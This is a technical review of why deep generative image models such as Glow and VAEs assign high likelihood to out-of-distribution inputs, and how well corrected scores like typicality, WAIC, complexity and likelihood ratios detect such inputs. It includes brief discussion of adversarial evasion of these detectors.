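If flows learn mostly local regularities that all natural images share, then the choice of training images should hardly affect how a flow ranks images by likelihood. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, trained separate Glows on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection. For every pair of models, the rank correlation between their image likelihoods was above 0.96. A Glow trained only on house numbers (SVHN) therefore ranks images in almost the same order as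 one trained only on animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10).

Crude local statistics reproduce much of this ranking. Schirrmeister and colleagues took the difference between each pixel and the mean of its 3×3 neighbourhood, estimated how common each difference is with a 100-bin histogram, and summed the log-probabilities over the image. This score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood, and small Glows trained on 8×8 patches reached 0.95. In all the datasets, most differences between neighbouring pixels are near zero, and they are most concentrated there in SVHN because its images are the smoothest.

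They also separated local texture from content with a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its crests. An image built from the amplitudes of one picture and the phases of another looks like the picture that supplied the phases. But its likelihood under Glow had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the picture that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with the likelihood of the picture that supplied the phases.

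Convolutions strengthen the effect because they process each pixel together with its surroundings. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced them with fully connected layers, the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST rose from 15% to 81%, although the model fitted its own training data much worse (4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9). *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (Just and Ghosal, 2019) also reports a milder inversion in two flows built from dense networks, and finds that a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix was highly competitive with the modern generative models.

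However, image architectures can't be the whole explanation. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu et al., 2019) reports a similar failure of density models on genomic sequences.

### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that holds for any kind of data. For outliers from a distribution Q and a model p_θ,

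E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − H[Q]

H[Q] is the entropy of the outliers, the average number of bits needed to encode them with the best possible code. The divergence KL(Q ‖ p_θ) is the average number of extra bits needed with the model's code instead. Suppose normal images have an entropy of 10,000 bits and the model fits them perfectly. Outliers with an entropy of 6,000 bits and a divergence of 1,500 bits take 7,500 bits on average, so they have a higher likelihood on average than the normal images.

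Two sets of scores can overlap a lot even when their averages differ. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to limit how much they can overlap. If the log-likelihood of outliers is higher than that of normal images by μ on average, and the difference between one outlier and one normal image has variance v, the outlier has the higher likelihood with probability at least 1 − v/μ². Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropy of any dataset, which is difficult in high dimensions.

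In 2026, Kim and Yoon tested the idea by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images to raise their entropy, then scoring them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily as the noise increased, approaching 100% once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded about 0.01.

On the usual 0-to-1 scale for pixels, that is about 2.6 of the 256 levels, and no code can store Gaussian noise of this size in fewer than about 3.4 bits per value. The original Glow needed 3.46 bits per value for a CIFAR-10 photograph, so the reversal occurs about where expected from the entropy account. The result is also strong evidence against contrast as the main cause. The noise raises the variance of SVHN's pixels by only about 0.2%, whereas matching CIFAR-10's variance would take an increase of 12% to 27%, depending on the colour channel. The result doesn't show whether entropy or local prediction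 is the cause, because noise both raises entropy and makes each pixel harder to predict.

### Intrinsic dimension

None of this explains why a model that gives house numbers such high likelihood never generates one. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, 2024) argue that a high-density region can contain almost no probability mass if its volume is small enough. Nalisnick and colleagues (*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, 2019) had already drawn this distinction between density and probability mass for their typical-set test.

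Kamkari and colleagues measure volume through local intrinsic dimension, the intrinsic dimension around a single point. They give the example of a model in three-dimensional space with two Gaussian clusters. The normal cluster is a thin sheet, with a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The outlier cluster is a thread, with σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and the model assigns it a small share δ of the probability. The thread is denser than the sheet at its centre whenever ε < σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the thread is about ten times as dense, but only one sample in a thousand comes from it.

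Each dimension that a cluster loses shrinks its volume by a factor of σ/ε, here 10,000. A model can therefore put a high density on low-dimensional outliers while giving them almost no total probability. It can't do the same for higher-dimensional outliers, because they fill more volume, and a high density there would mean that the model generated them. This explains the one-way pattern. Kamkari and colleagues estimated the dimension at a point in a flow trained on FashionMNIST by counting the directions that the flow does not squash almost flat. MNIST digits had lower estimated dimensions and higher likelihoods than clothing.

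### Model error or a property of likelihood?

According to all these accounts, smooth and repetitive images get high likelihood, and the objects in them have little effect on it. The accounts differ on whether a better model would fix this.

Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, blame model error. In their example, maximum likelihood fits a single Gaussian to data with separate modes, and the fitted density peaks between them, at a point highly atypical of the data. They argue that image models are probably misspecified too. By contrast, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, built a different test that worked well under the usual evaluation settings, and concluded that the failures of likelihood are not conclusive evidence of a miscalibrated model.

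When the model changes but the datasets don't, the entropies stay the same and only the divergences can change. The fully connected Glow went from 15% to 81% in this way. Kamkari and colleagues found a larger gap with FashionMNIST as normal data and the handwritten characters of Omniglot as outliers. Likelihood reached an AUROC of 8.5% with a flow and 95.2% with a diffusion model. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, however, both models scored about 6%. Low entropy or dimension therefore makes an inversion possible, but whether it happens also depends on the model.

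Poor fit to the training data does not generally explain these high likelihoods either. The fully connected Glow detected outliers better even though it fitted the training data worse. Kamkari and colleagues also found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave notably lower likelihoods to images it had generated itself than to MNIST digits. A flow's density is exactly right for its own samples, so a mismatch between the model and the "normal" data cannot explain this result.

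If real photographs and house numbers never overlap, there is still an error somewhere, because a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give SVHN a density of zero and an average log-likelihood of minus infinity. Nobody observes this, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that model fit may be part of the problem. Kamkari and colleagues also accept that the density around the outliers is wrong, but they stress that the region holds so little probability that the model can be good everywhere else. Most plausibly, the bias of convolutional networks towards local regularities puts false density on simple images, and training barely penalises it.

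### Raising likelihood without a gradient

An attacker can exploit the high likelihood of simple, smooth images without knowing the detector's weights. Blurring an outlier makes its pixels easier to predict, and pulling its values towards grey reduces its variance. Halving the contrast of a set of images also lowers its entropy by one bit per pixel value, ignoring rounding. The greyed photographs of Nalisnick and colleagues and the block-averaged ones of Osada and colleagues are in effect attacks of this kind, although neither team intended them as attacks. Adding noise has the opposite effect and could cause false alarms on normal images.

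The attacker doesn't need a copy of the model to check whether the edits are raising the likelihood. A Glow model trained on other photographs would rank the edited images in nearly the same order, and PNG file size would give a rougher version of that ranking. A detector could also reject images with suspiciously high likelihood, but then the attacker only has to stop blurring when the file is about as large as a normal image's.

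Changing an image by gradient ascent to raise its likelihood also makes it smoother. Schirrmeister and colleagues fixed the part of a Glow model's code that carries the global shape and adjusted the rest to maximise likelihood. The overall shapes remained visible, but the fine structure blurred away.

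## Would a perfect density model solve the problem?

A perfect density model would give every input its true density under the distribution of normal data. If the normal data were CIFAR-10 photographs, it would probably reject the house numbers in SVHN. It would still accept some other outliers, and which ones would depend partly on how engineers encoded the inputs.

### The typical set

A Gaussian's density is highest at its mean, but in high dimensions its samples almost never fall near that point. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* suggests that something similar happens with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, the log-density in nats is

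log p(x) = −392·log(2π) − ½‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖² is the sum of 784 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, so samples lie close to radius √784 = 28, and the standard deviation of the radius is about 0.7. At the origin ‖x‖² is 0, so the log-density there is 784/2 = 392 nats higher than at a typical sample, which is a density ratio of about 10¹⁷⁰.

Samples miss the origin because there is so little volume around it. A ball of radius 14 has 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶, of the volume of a ball of radius 28. Even if the density were 10¹⁷⁰ times higher throughout the smaller ball, that ball would hold less than 10⁻⁶⁵ of the probability.

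The typical set contains the points whose log-density is close to the average for the distribution. Here it is a thin shell with a radius of about 28. The log-density of samples has a standard deviation of about 20 nats, so the log-density at the origin is about 20 standard deviations above average.

If images of house numbers lie near a peak like this in the true distribution of CIFAR-10, even a perfect model would give them high density, so better training could not help. A detector would have to flag inputs that are too likely as well as those that are too unlikely, as the typicality test does. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still describes high density outside the typical set as an inherent limitation of likelihood.

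Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary for deciding which inputs are outliers. Their example is a long series of independent coin flips that each come up 1 with probability 75%. With 784 flips, a typical sequence has about 588 ones. The sequence of all ones is outside the typical set, although it is more than 10⁹³ times as probable as any particular sequence with 588 ones. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, so small size and high probability don't single out the typical set.

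Li, Lu and colleagues make a related point about the Gaussian in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. The average of a sample's coordinates is close to 0, and at the origin it is exactly 0, so the origin looks perfectly typical when judged by this average instead of the radius. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 looks typical by its radius, which is exactly 28, but its average is 28 standard deviations too high. Someone therefore has to choose which feature matters before any point can be called typical.

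### Densities change with the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh go further and question whether density can define outliers at all. They propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's verdicts should not change when engineers re-express the same inputs through a continuous, invertible function. Such a function loses no information, so whatever made an input an outlier is still there. Densities do change, however, by the same formula that flows use. In one dimension, if z = f(x) and f is increasing, it becomes

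p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / f′(x)

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

Suppose x has a standard Gaussian distribution. The density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = 3, so a threshold between these values rejects 3 and accepts 0. Now let z = f(x), where f is the cumulative distribution function Φ, which gives the probability that a sample is below x. This function is invertible, so x can be recovered from z. It moves the two points to z = 0.5 and z = 0.9987. The slope of Φ is the Gaussian density itself, so the new density is p_X(x)/p_X(x) = 1 at every point between 0 and 1. A density threshold can no longer separate the two points, and neither can the typicality test, because every point has exactly the average log-density.

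Other functions can produce almost any ranking. If the slope of f is p_X(x)/s(x), where s(x) is a positive score chosen for each point, the formula divides p_X(x) by that slope and gives s(x) as the point's new density. In higher dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh need to change only one coordinate to do this.

Requiring the new data to follow a fixed distribution doesn't prevent the problem. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a function that swaps the densities of any inlier and any outlier but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The function rotates a small region in which the two points are opposite each other. A representation can therefore be perfectly Gaussian even when its densities don't indicate which inputs are unusual.

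They also give an example with colour pixels. About 99.9% of the pixels are near-black shades, one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a slightly lighter dark grey. A perfect density model would flag only the dark grey pixels, although most people would pick out the white ones as anomalies. The near-black shades fill 1,000 times as much colour space as the white ones, so both groups have a density of about 10⁻³, while the dark grey has a density of 10⁻⁴.

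Le Lan and Dinh warn that attackers could use their construction to manipulate a detector without modifying the learned model. They would need to control how the system encodes its inputs, whereas an attacker with a crafted input only has to submit an image.

### The case for blaming the model

Zhang and colleagues attribute the known failures to errors in the models. They think it is reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, meaning that no image has positive density under both distributions. They acknowledge that this assumption can't be tested, but if it holds, plain likelihood from a perfect model would reach an AUROC of 100%.

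A very small error can reverse the ranking. In their example, a million normal images are equally probable, and there are 100 outliers with a true probability of zero. A model assigns 0.01% of the probability to the outliers and the rest to the normal images, so each outlier has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and each normal image has slightly less. The model's average negative log-likelihood on normal images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156 nats, and it generates an outlier about once in 10,000 samples.

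The same arithmetic works for the much larger density gap in real flows. Glow's density was about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. Suppose each dataset fills a box in pixel space with uniform density, and the SVHN box is 46% as wide in each of the 3,072 dimensions. Despite its higher density, the SVHN box has so little volume that it holds only about 10⁻⁴² times as much probability as the CIFAR-10 box. An error this small would have almost no effect on held-out likelihood or sample quality.

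Autoregressive models, like the flows Kirichenko and colleagues studied, have enough capacity to assign outliers low likelihood. When Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST and lower that of MNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST rose from 9.7% to 100%, while the average log-likelihood of FashionMNIST fell only from −1,550 to −1,562, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. But the model had trained on the same outliers used to test it, so the experiment gives no reason to expect the same success with unfamiliar ones.

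### Every score has a blind spot

Zhang and colleagues prove that no score can guarantee better-than-chance detection of every outlier distribution, even if the designer knows the true density of the normal data. A score reduces each input to one number. Under mild conditions, some outlier distribution always produces the same distribution of scores as the normal data, so the detector's AUROC on it is 50%.

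For example, suppose the normal data follow a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, and we create outliers by moving each sample onto the line x₁ = x₂ without changing its distance from the origin. The Gaussian's density depends only on this distance, so the outliers have exactly the same distribution of likelihoods as the normal data. Likelihood and typicality scores therefore detect them no better than chance. A score based on the difference between x₁ and x₂ would catch these outliers but miss others.

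The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because some of the outlier distributions it covers consist of inputs that are individually indistinguishable from normal ones. In their other example, Zhang and colleagues reflect half of the Gaussian's samples so that all the samples fall in two opposite quadrants. Any one of those points could easily have been a normal sample, so a detector that checks one input at a time has no reasonable basis for flagging it. Designers therefore have to specify which outliers they care about.

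### How far do the two views conflict?

The main disagreement is about support. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing coordinates cannot turn a density of zero into a positive one, so it cannot make an input outside the support look normal. Le Lan and Dinh assume the density is positive everywhere. They reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in either dataset would make this true, and they advise scepticism about claims that image distributions are completely disjoint.

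Noise gives every image a positive density, but that density can still be extremely low. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, and an image of a house number differs by 0.1 at every pixel value from the nearest image that CIFAR-10 could contain. The noise term lowers the house number's log-density by about 153,600 nats, compared with 1,536 for a typical noisy photograph. A perfect model in pixel coordinates would therefore still reject the house number. A change of coordinates could reverse the ranking, but only by compressing the space around house numbers by an enormous factor.

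PixelCNN++ provides more evidence that the models are at fault. It outputs probabilities, and re-encoding 8-bit images without loss does not change their true probabilities, yet it shows the inversion too. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction does not directly apply to discrete data, but they argue that the choice of categories can have a similar effect. For example, Li and colleagues describe a dataset that is half dogs, split evenly into 1,000 breeds, and half cats, split evenly into 10. Each dog breed is 100 times less likely than each cat breed, so a perfect model of breeds would make every dog look suspicious.

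Zhang and colleagues therefore have the better explanation of the SVHN result, but Le Lan and Dinh are right that density alone doesn't define an outlier. The typical-set account's need for overlapping supports isn't enough reason to dismiss it, though Zhang and colleagues suggest it is. They note that overlap makes perfect detection impossible, but in the 784-dimensional Gaussian the unavoidable error from outliers near the origin is below 10⁻⁶⁵.

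Both teams conclude that a detector needs an assumption about the outliers. One way to include it is to score each input by the ratio of its density under the normal data to its density under a background distribution that represents the expected outliers. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) argues that such ratios are the principled method and not just a patch for likelihood. How well they work depends on how closely the background distribution matches the actual outliers.

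### Better models that detect worse

Li and colleagues argue that the relevant quantity is the probability that x came from a different distribution, not p(x). In their one-dimensional example, normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The true density of the normal data gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly places the normal mean at −2 reaches 92.1%, because its density falls as x increases over nearly all the data.

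However, the wrong model does better because of where the outliers happen to be. If their mean were −2 instead, its AUROC would be 14.5%, while the true density would still reach 85.5%.

The same caution applies to their degraded Gaussian mixture. They fitted it to feature vectors from ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, using one covariance matrix for all classes. They then gradually replaced that matrix with the identity matrix, under which all features have the same variance and are uncorrelated. As the fit worsened, AUROC steadily improved on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside the training set.

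A likely reason is that the fitted covariance gives great weight to directions in which normal features hardly vary, whether or not outliers differ there. In a related test with four classifiers, Li and colleagues used both normal data and outliers to select the most useful directions, which improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But no single choice suited every outlier set, and the best 32 directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on others.

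Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect when they knew the true density of the normal data, which they sampled from a fully trained flow, Glow. They trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of these samples for only 50 epochs. The smaller model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but detected CelebA faces slightly better, with an AUROC of 98% against 96%. They see this as an awkward consequence of assuming that the supports of the normal data and the outliers overlap. Li and colleagues regard such results as evidence against using generative models as detectors.

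*Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (2024) accepts the mismatch and reports state-of-the-art detection from small VAEs with poor likelihoods. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* reports that energy-based models, which learn a density without its normalising constant, can also assign low likelihood to the familiar problem outliers even where their density estimates are inaccurate.

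Li and colleagues also tested the Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator trained on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels. They scored images by the diffusion loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood. The model detected photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on Describable Textures, a collection of close-up patterns. It often reconstructed noisy textures accurately, even though it never trained on that dataset. A strong generator can therefore be a poor detector, but we can't infer from this result how a perfect density would perform, because the model's own density may be wrong on textures.

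### Likelihood on learned features

Two other papers from 2025 are more favourable to likelihood, though neither replies directly to Li and colleagues. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas et al., 2025) argues that the problem lies in image space and that likelihood is not inherently flawed. The paper's diffusion model still gave SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 when it worked on pixels, but it ranked the two correctly when it worked on features from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

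They then used ImageNet as normal data and trained diffusion models on features from three encoders trained without labels. The table gives AUROCs for these models and, for comparison, for a simple nearest-neighbour distance.

| Encoder | Likelihood: iNaturalist | Likelihood: Textures | Likelihood: average of four outlier sets | Nearest neighbours: average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 41.4% | 89.1% | 63.8% | 66.6% |
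| DINO | 86.7% | 96.6% | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| DINOv2 | 99.3% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.1% |

Changing the encoder moves the average by up to 29 points, while changing the score moves it by less than three. On iNaturalist, the same likelihood method ranges from worse than guessing to nearly perfect, depending on the encoder. These results illustrate Le Lan and Dinh's point that coordinates matter, although the encoders also discard information, which an invertible function can't do. DINOv2 was trained on a much larger image collection than the other two encoders, so its features may already distinguish many of the outliers.

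In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove that a density threshold achieves the highest attainable AUROC if outliers are spread uniformly over the chosen space. Their diffusion model on classifier features reached 86.9% with CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, a pair on which pixel likelihood barely beats guessing. With the datasets reversed, it reached 73.1%. They conjecture that some transformation can always make the outliers uniform, but finding it would require knowing how the outliers are distributed.

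## Do corrected likelihood scores work, and do they withstand an attacker?

Several corrected likelihood scores can separate SVHN from CIFAR-10, the pair on which plain likelihood fails worst, but nearly all of them do badly on some other pair. Much less evidence exists on whether these scores withstand attackers. The two experiments described below used inputs crafted to attack something other than the corrected score.

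### Looking for the usual likelihood

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* turns the idea of a typical set into a test. For a batch of M inputs, it computes

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

and flags the whole batch if ε̂ is above a threshold. H is the model's entropy, which the test estimates as the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. (In all but one setting, estimating it from the model's own samples worked no better, and sometimes much worse.) To set the threshold, the experimenters drew 50 random batches of size M from held-out normal images and took the 99th percentile of their ε̂ values.

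With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and 100% of ten-image ones, with false alarms on about 1% of normal batches. Larger batches are easier to judge because averaging over M images shrinks the random variation by a factor of √M without changing the gap between the datasets. However, all the images in a batch have to come from the same source, and many detectors receive only one input at a time.

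Bigger batches don't help if the two datasets have similar average likelihoods. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150. With Glow trained on CelebA, the average for CIFAR-10 images was even closer to H than the average for held-out faces, so no threshold could have flagged the CIFAR-10 images without also flagging the faces.

Serrà and colleagues tried a single-image version, which scores each image by how far its log-likelihood is from the average. With Glow, it raised the AUROC for SVHN from 8.3% to 84.5%, but lowered the AUROC for CelebA from 62.1% to 45.8%.

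### Penalising disagreement between models

Choi and colleagues train five models from different starting weights and compute the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, or WAIC:

WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)]

WAIC combines the mean and variance across the five models, and a low value marks an outlier. The reasoning is that training constrains the likelihood of normal inputs, while the likelihood of an unfamiliar input depends on random differences between training runs. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 7.5% with one Glow model to 100% with WAIC. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, using VAEs, it rose from 42.3% to 76.6%. WAIC did not help with upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs (AUROC 50.4%).

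The result puzzled Choi and colleagues. When they had fitted ensembles of Gaussians to samples from a Gaussian, WAIC, like plain likelihood, was highest at the centre, far from the typical set. If the house-number images had high likelihood because they were near such a centre, WAIC should have failed to flag them.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* reports a failed attempt to replicate the result. With five Glows, the WAIC scores of SVHN images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or were higher. Switching optimiser and adding early stopping, the two known differences from the original set-up, did not change this. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) also got only 50.4% for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where Choi and colleagues had reported 99.7%.

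A rough calculation suggests why WAIC might be so fragile. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model assigned SVHN a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits (2,290 nats) per image higher than CIFAR-10. To cancel that gap, the variance between models has to be 2,290 higher for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, which requires a standard deviation of only 48 nats, or about 0.02 bits per dimension. Differences this small between training runs could decide whether the method works. The result also depends on the units, because the formula subtracts a squared quantity from an unsquared one. With likelihoods in bits per dimension, the models would have to disagree by about 1 bit per dimension, nearly 50 times as much.

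### Subtracting a second model

Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by subtracting an image's compressed size L(x) from its code length under the model, both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under Glow and 4 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 under Glow and 2 under the compressor. Glow gives the house number the higher likelihood, but S is 0.4 for the house number and −0.5 for the photograph, so the detector scores the house number as more novel. The compressor acts as a general-purpose model that assigns x the probability 2^(−L(x)), so S is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

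With Glow and the FLIF compressor, the AUROC for SVHN rose from 8.3% to 95.0%. The gains were smaller on outliers that resemble CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 reached 73.6% with Glow, and even that overstates the method's performance, since held-out CIFAR-10 photographs scored 61.8% when treated as outliers. With PixelCNN++, the correction lowered the AUROC for TinyImageNet photographs from 64.2% to 58.9%.

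Detection also depends heavily on the compressor. For FashionMNIST against MNIST with Glow, the AUROC was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. For SVHN, however, JPEG2000 did best, at 97.4%. A designer without examples of outliers would have trouble choosing a compressor.

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* replaces the compressor with a second neural network, p₀, trained on randomly perturbed copies of the normal images:

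LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

The perturbations destroy the objects but preserve much of the background, so both networks should learn the background equally well and its contribution should cancel in the ratio. The method was motivated by PixelCNN++ models of FashionMNIST, whose likelihoods correlated closely with the proportion of black pixels in an image. The ratio raised the AUROC for MNIST from 9.1% to 99.6%. The FashionMNIST images with the highest ratios showed prototypical shirts and bags, and those with the lowest showed rare patterns, which suggests that the ratio responds to more than the background.

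Serrà and colleagues quote an AUROC of 91.2% for this method on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Its designers have to choose how strongly to perturb the images and how strongly to regularise p₀. For CIFAR-10, they chose both settings using greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs as stand-in outliers, so tuning the method requires some idea of what outliers look like.

### Refitting the encoder

A VAE raises a separate problem, because its bound on the likelihood depends on how well the encoder guesses the codes. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, observe that many of the existing corrections fail on VAEs, and propose a score that uses the encoder's errors:

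LR(x) = max_τ L(x; θ, τ) − L(x; θ, τ_φ(x))

L is the ELBO, θ are the decoder's weights, and τ is the mean and variance of the distribution over codes. The second term uses the encoder's estimate, τ_φ(x), and the first uses the best values for this one image, found by gradient steps that start from that estimate. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains the intuition as a comparison between a model fitted to the whole training set and an ideal model fitted to a single input. For a normal image, the two should be close.

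Suppose refitting improves a normal image's ELBO from −2,000 to −1,990 nats, and an outlier's from −1,500 to −1,400. The outlier has the higher ELBO both before and after, but its regret is 100 nats and the normal image's is 10. Xiao and colleagues report that likelihood regret gave the best overall detection among the methods they compared on VAEs. However, the score can miss an outlier if the encoder's original codes for it are already good, because refitting then improves the ELBO very little, whatever the image shows. It also requires an optimisation run for every input.

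### The older corrections on one flow

The original papers used different models, so their figures are hard to compare. Kim and Yoon reran several corrections on ResFlow, and the table gives AUROCs for some of their pairs. "Typicality" here means the distance from the average log-likelihood.

| Normal data | Outliers | Likelihood | Complexity | Typicality | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
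| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.6% | 79.4% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 63.5% | 62.5% | 36.3% | 70.2% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 1.6% | 80.0% | 94.9% | 44.6% |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 57.4% | 60.8% | 18.3% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 88.0% | 88.1% | 77.0% | 97.2% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 97.9% | 34.1% | 96.9% | 8.7% |

All three corrections fix the well-known failure of plain likelihood. But when MNIST is the normal data, plain likelihood works almost perfectly, and subtracting the compressed size or the background model's likelihood ruins detection. The typicality score is safer there, but it lowers a mediocre result for CelebA faces to well below chance. None of the three reliably replaces likelihood when the designer doesn't know which outliers will appear.

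### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Kim and Yoon's correction, SPEM, uses their finding that added noise lowers the likelihood of house-number images. It adds more noise to images less similar to the training data. A fixed classifier, ResNet-152, first extracts the image's features, and λ is their highest cosine similarity to the features of any training image. SPEM then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to the image, where α is 0.4, and computes the flow's log-likelihood of the noisy image. The standard deviation is 0.04 for an image with a similarity of 0.9 and 0.16 for one with a similarity of 0.6.

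SPEM reached 99.2% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but λ alone, without any flow, reached 99.5%. SPEM reached at least 92% on all ten pairs but beat λ on only one, by 0.03 percentage points. A variant that gives the flow only the scaled noise, without the image, did about as well as SPEM. Kim and Yoon don't claim to improve on similarity, and present the results as evidence that entropy, not content, governs the flow's likelihoods.

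Another test used a λ that was random and only weakly informative, with an AUROC of about 76%. SPEM then reached 78% to 82% with SVHN as normal data, so the flow improved on λ. But plain likelihood exceeds 99% on those pairs, so the poor similarity signal mostly made a good score worse.

The strong 2025 results for likelihood computed on pretrained encoders' features raise a similar question, because the choice of encoder affected Ding and colleagues' results far more than the choice of score did.

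Montazeran and Köthe keep the flow but change the score. For each layer l of a Glow, they compute how strongly an input would pull on that layer's weights:

S_l(x) = log ‖∇_{θ_l} log p(x)‖²

An unfamiliar input should require larger changes to the weights, so the method fits a Gaussian to each layer's values on held-out normal images, then adds up how improbable a new input's values are. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this gave an AUROC of 86.5% after 100 passes through the data and 81.9% after the full 250.

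This is consistent with what Nalisnick and colleagues found earlier, that early stopping fails to fix likelihood, because the score here is different. Early stopping doesn't always help this score, either. For CIFAR-10 against 32×32 ImageNet photographs, the partly trained model reached 58.9% and the fully trained one 70.0%. Montazeran and Köthe also report a different early stopping point for each training set, and a designer without outliers to test on has no clear way to find it.

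The batch test for probabilistic circuits that Bhumika K and colleagues developed in 2026 averages the probability at each of many points inside the circuit over the batch, then measures the distance between these averages and the values expected under the circuit:

d = ‖μ_P − μ̂_Q‖₂

The circuit's structure makes it possible to calculate μ_P and an approximate threshold without held-out data. Across five tabular datasets, with one class treated as normal and the others as outliers, the new test detected 71.6% of outlier batches of ten inputs and 98.7% of batches of 100. For batches of 100, the circuit's overall likelihood detected 54.2% and typicality detected 60.8%. The new test detected 4.0% of single outliers, no better than its target false-alarm rate of 5%.

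Large batches cause a different problem because, as batches grow, the test starts to detect small errors in the circuit itself and treats them as novelty. It wrongly flagged 17.8% of normal batches of 1,000 black-and-white MNIST digits shrunk to 7×7 pixels, and 82.3% at the full 28×28 resolution. Bhumika K and colleagues did not test colour photographs, so their results don't show whether the test solves the CIFAR-10 and SVHN problem.

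### An attack on a VAE's likelihood

In their 2018 experiments, Choi and colleagues used FGSM to raise the likelihood bound that a VAE assigned to an input, then tried to detect the altered inputs. The AUROC of the bound fell to 0% for a VAE trained on MNIST and to 0.1% for one trained on FashionMNIST. But the rate term, KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), detected the same inputs with an AUROC of 100% in both cases.

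Their explanation is that the bound's other term, distortion (the error in rebuilding the image), is much larger than the rate, so the attack mainly lowers distortion. Suppose a normal image has a distortion of 100 nats and a rate of 20, and an outlier has 600 and 40. If the attack changes the outlier's distortion to 50 and its rate to 60, its total of 110 is better than the normal image's 120, but its rate is still three times as high.

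That makes the rate a good detector of attacks on the bound. It doesn't show that the rate resists an attack on itself, because this attacker had no reason to lower it. With a standard Gaussian prior, the rate is

½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

where μ and σ are the encoder's outputs for each code dimension. It falls to zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, and an attacker can follow its gradient through the encoder like any other. (The VAEs in the experiment had a learned prior, for which the rate has no such simple formula, but it is still differentiable.) If the detector checks only the rate, the image doesn't even need to reconstruct well.

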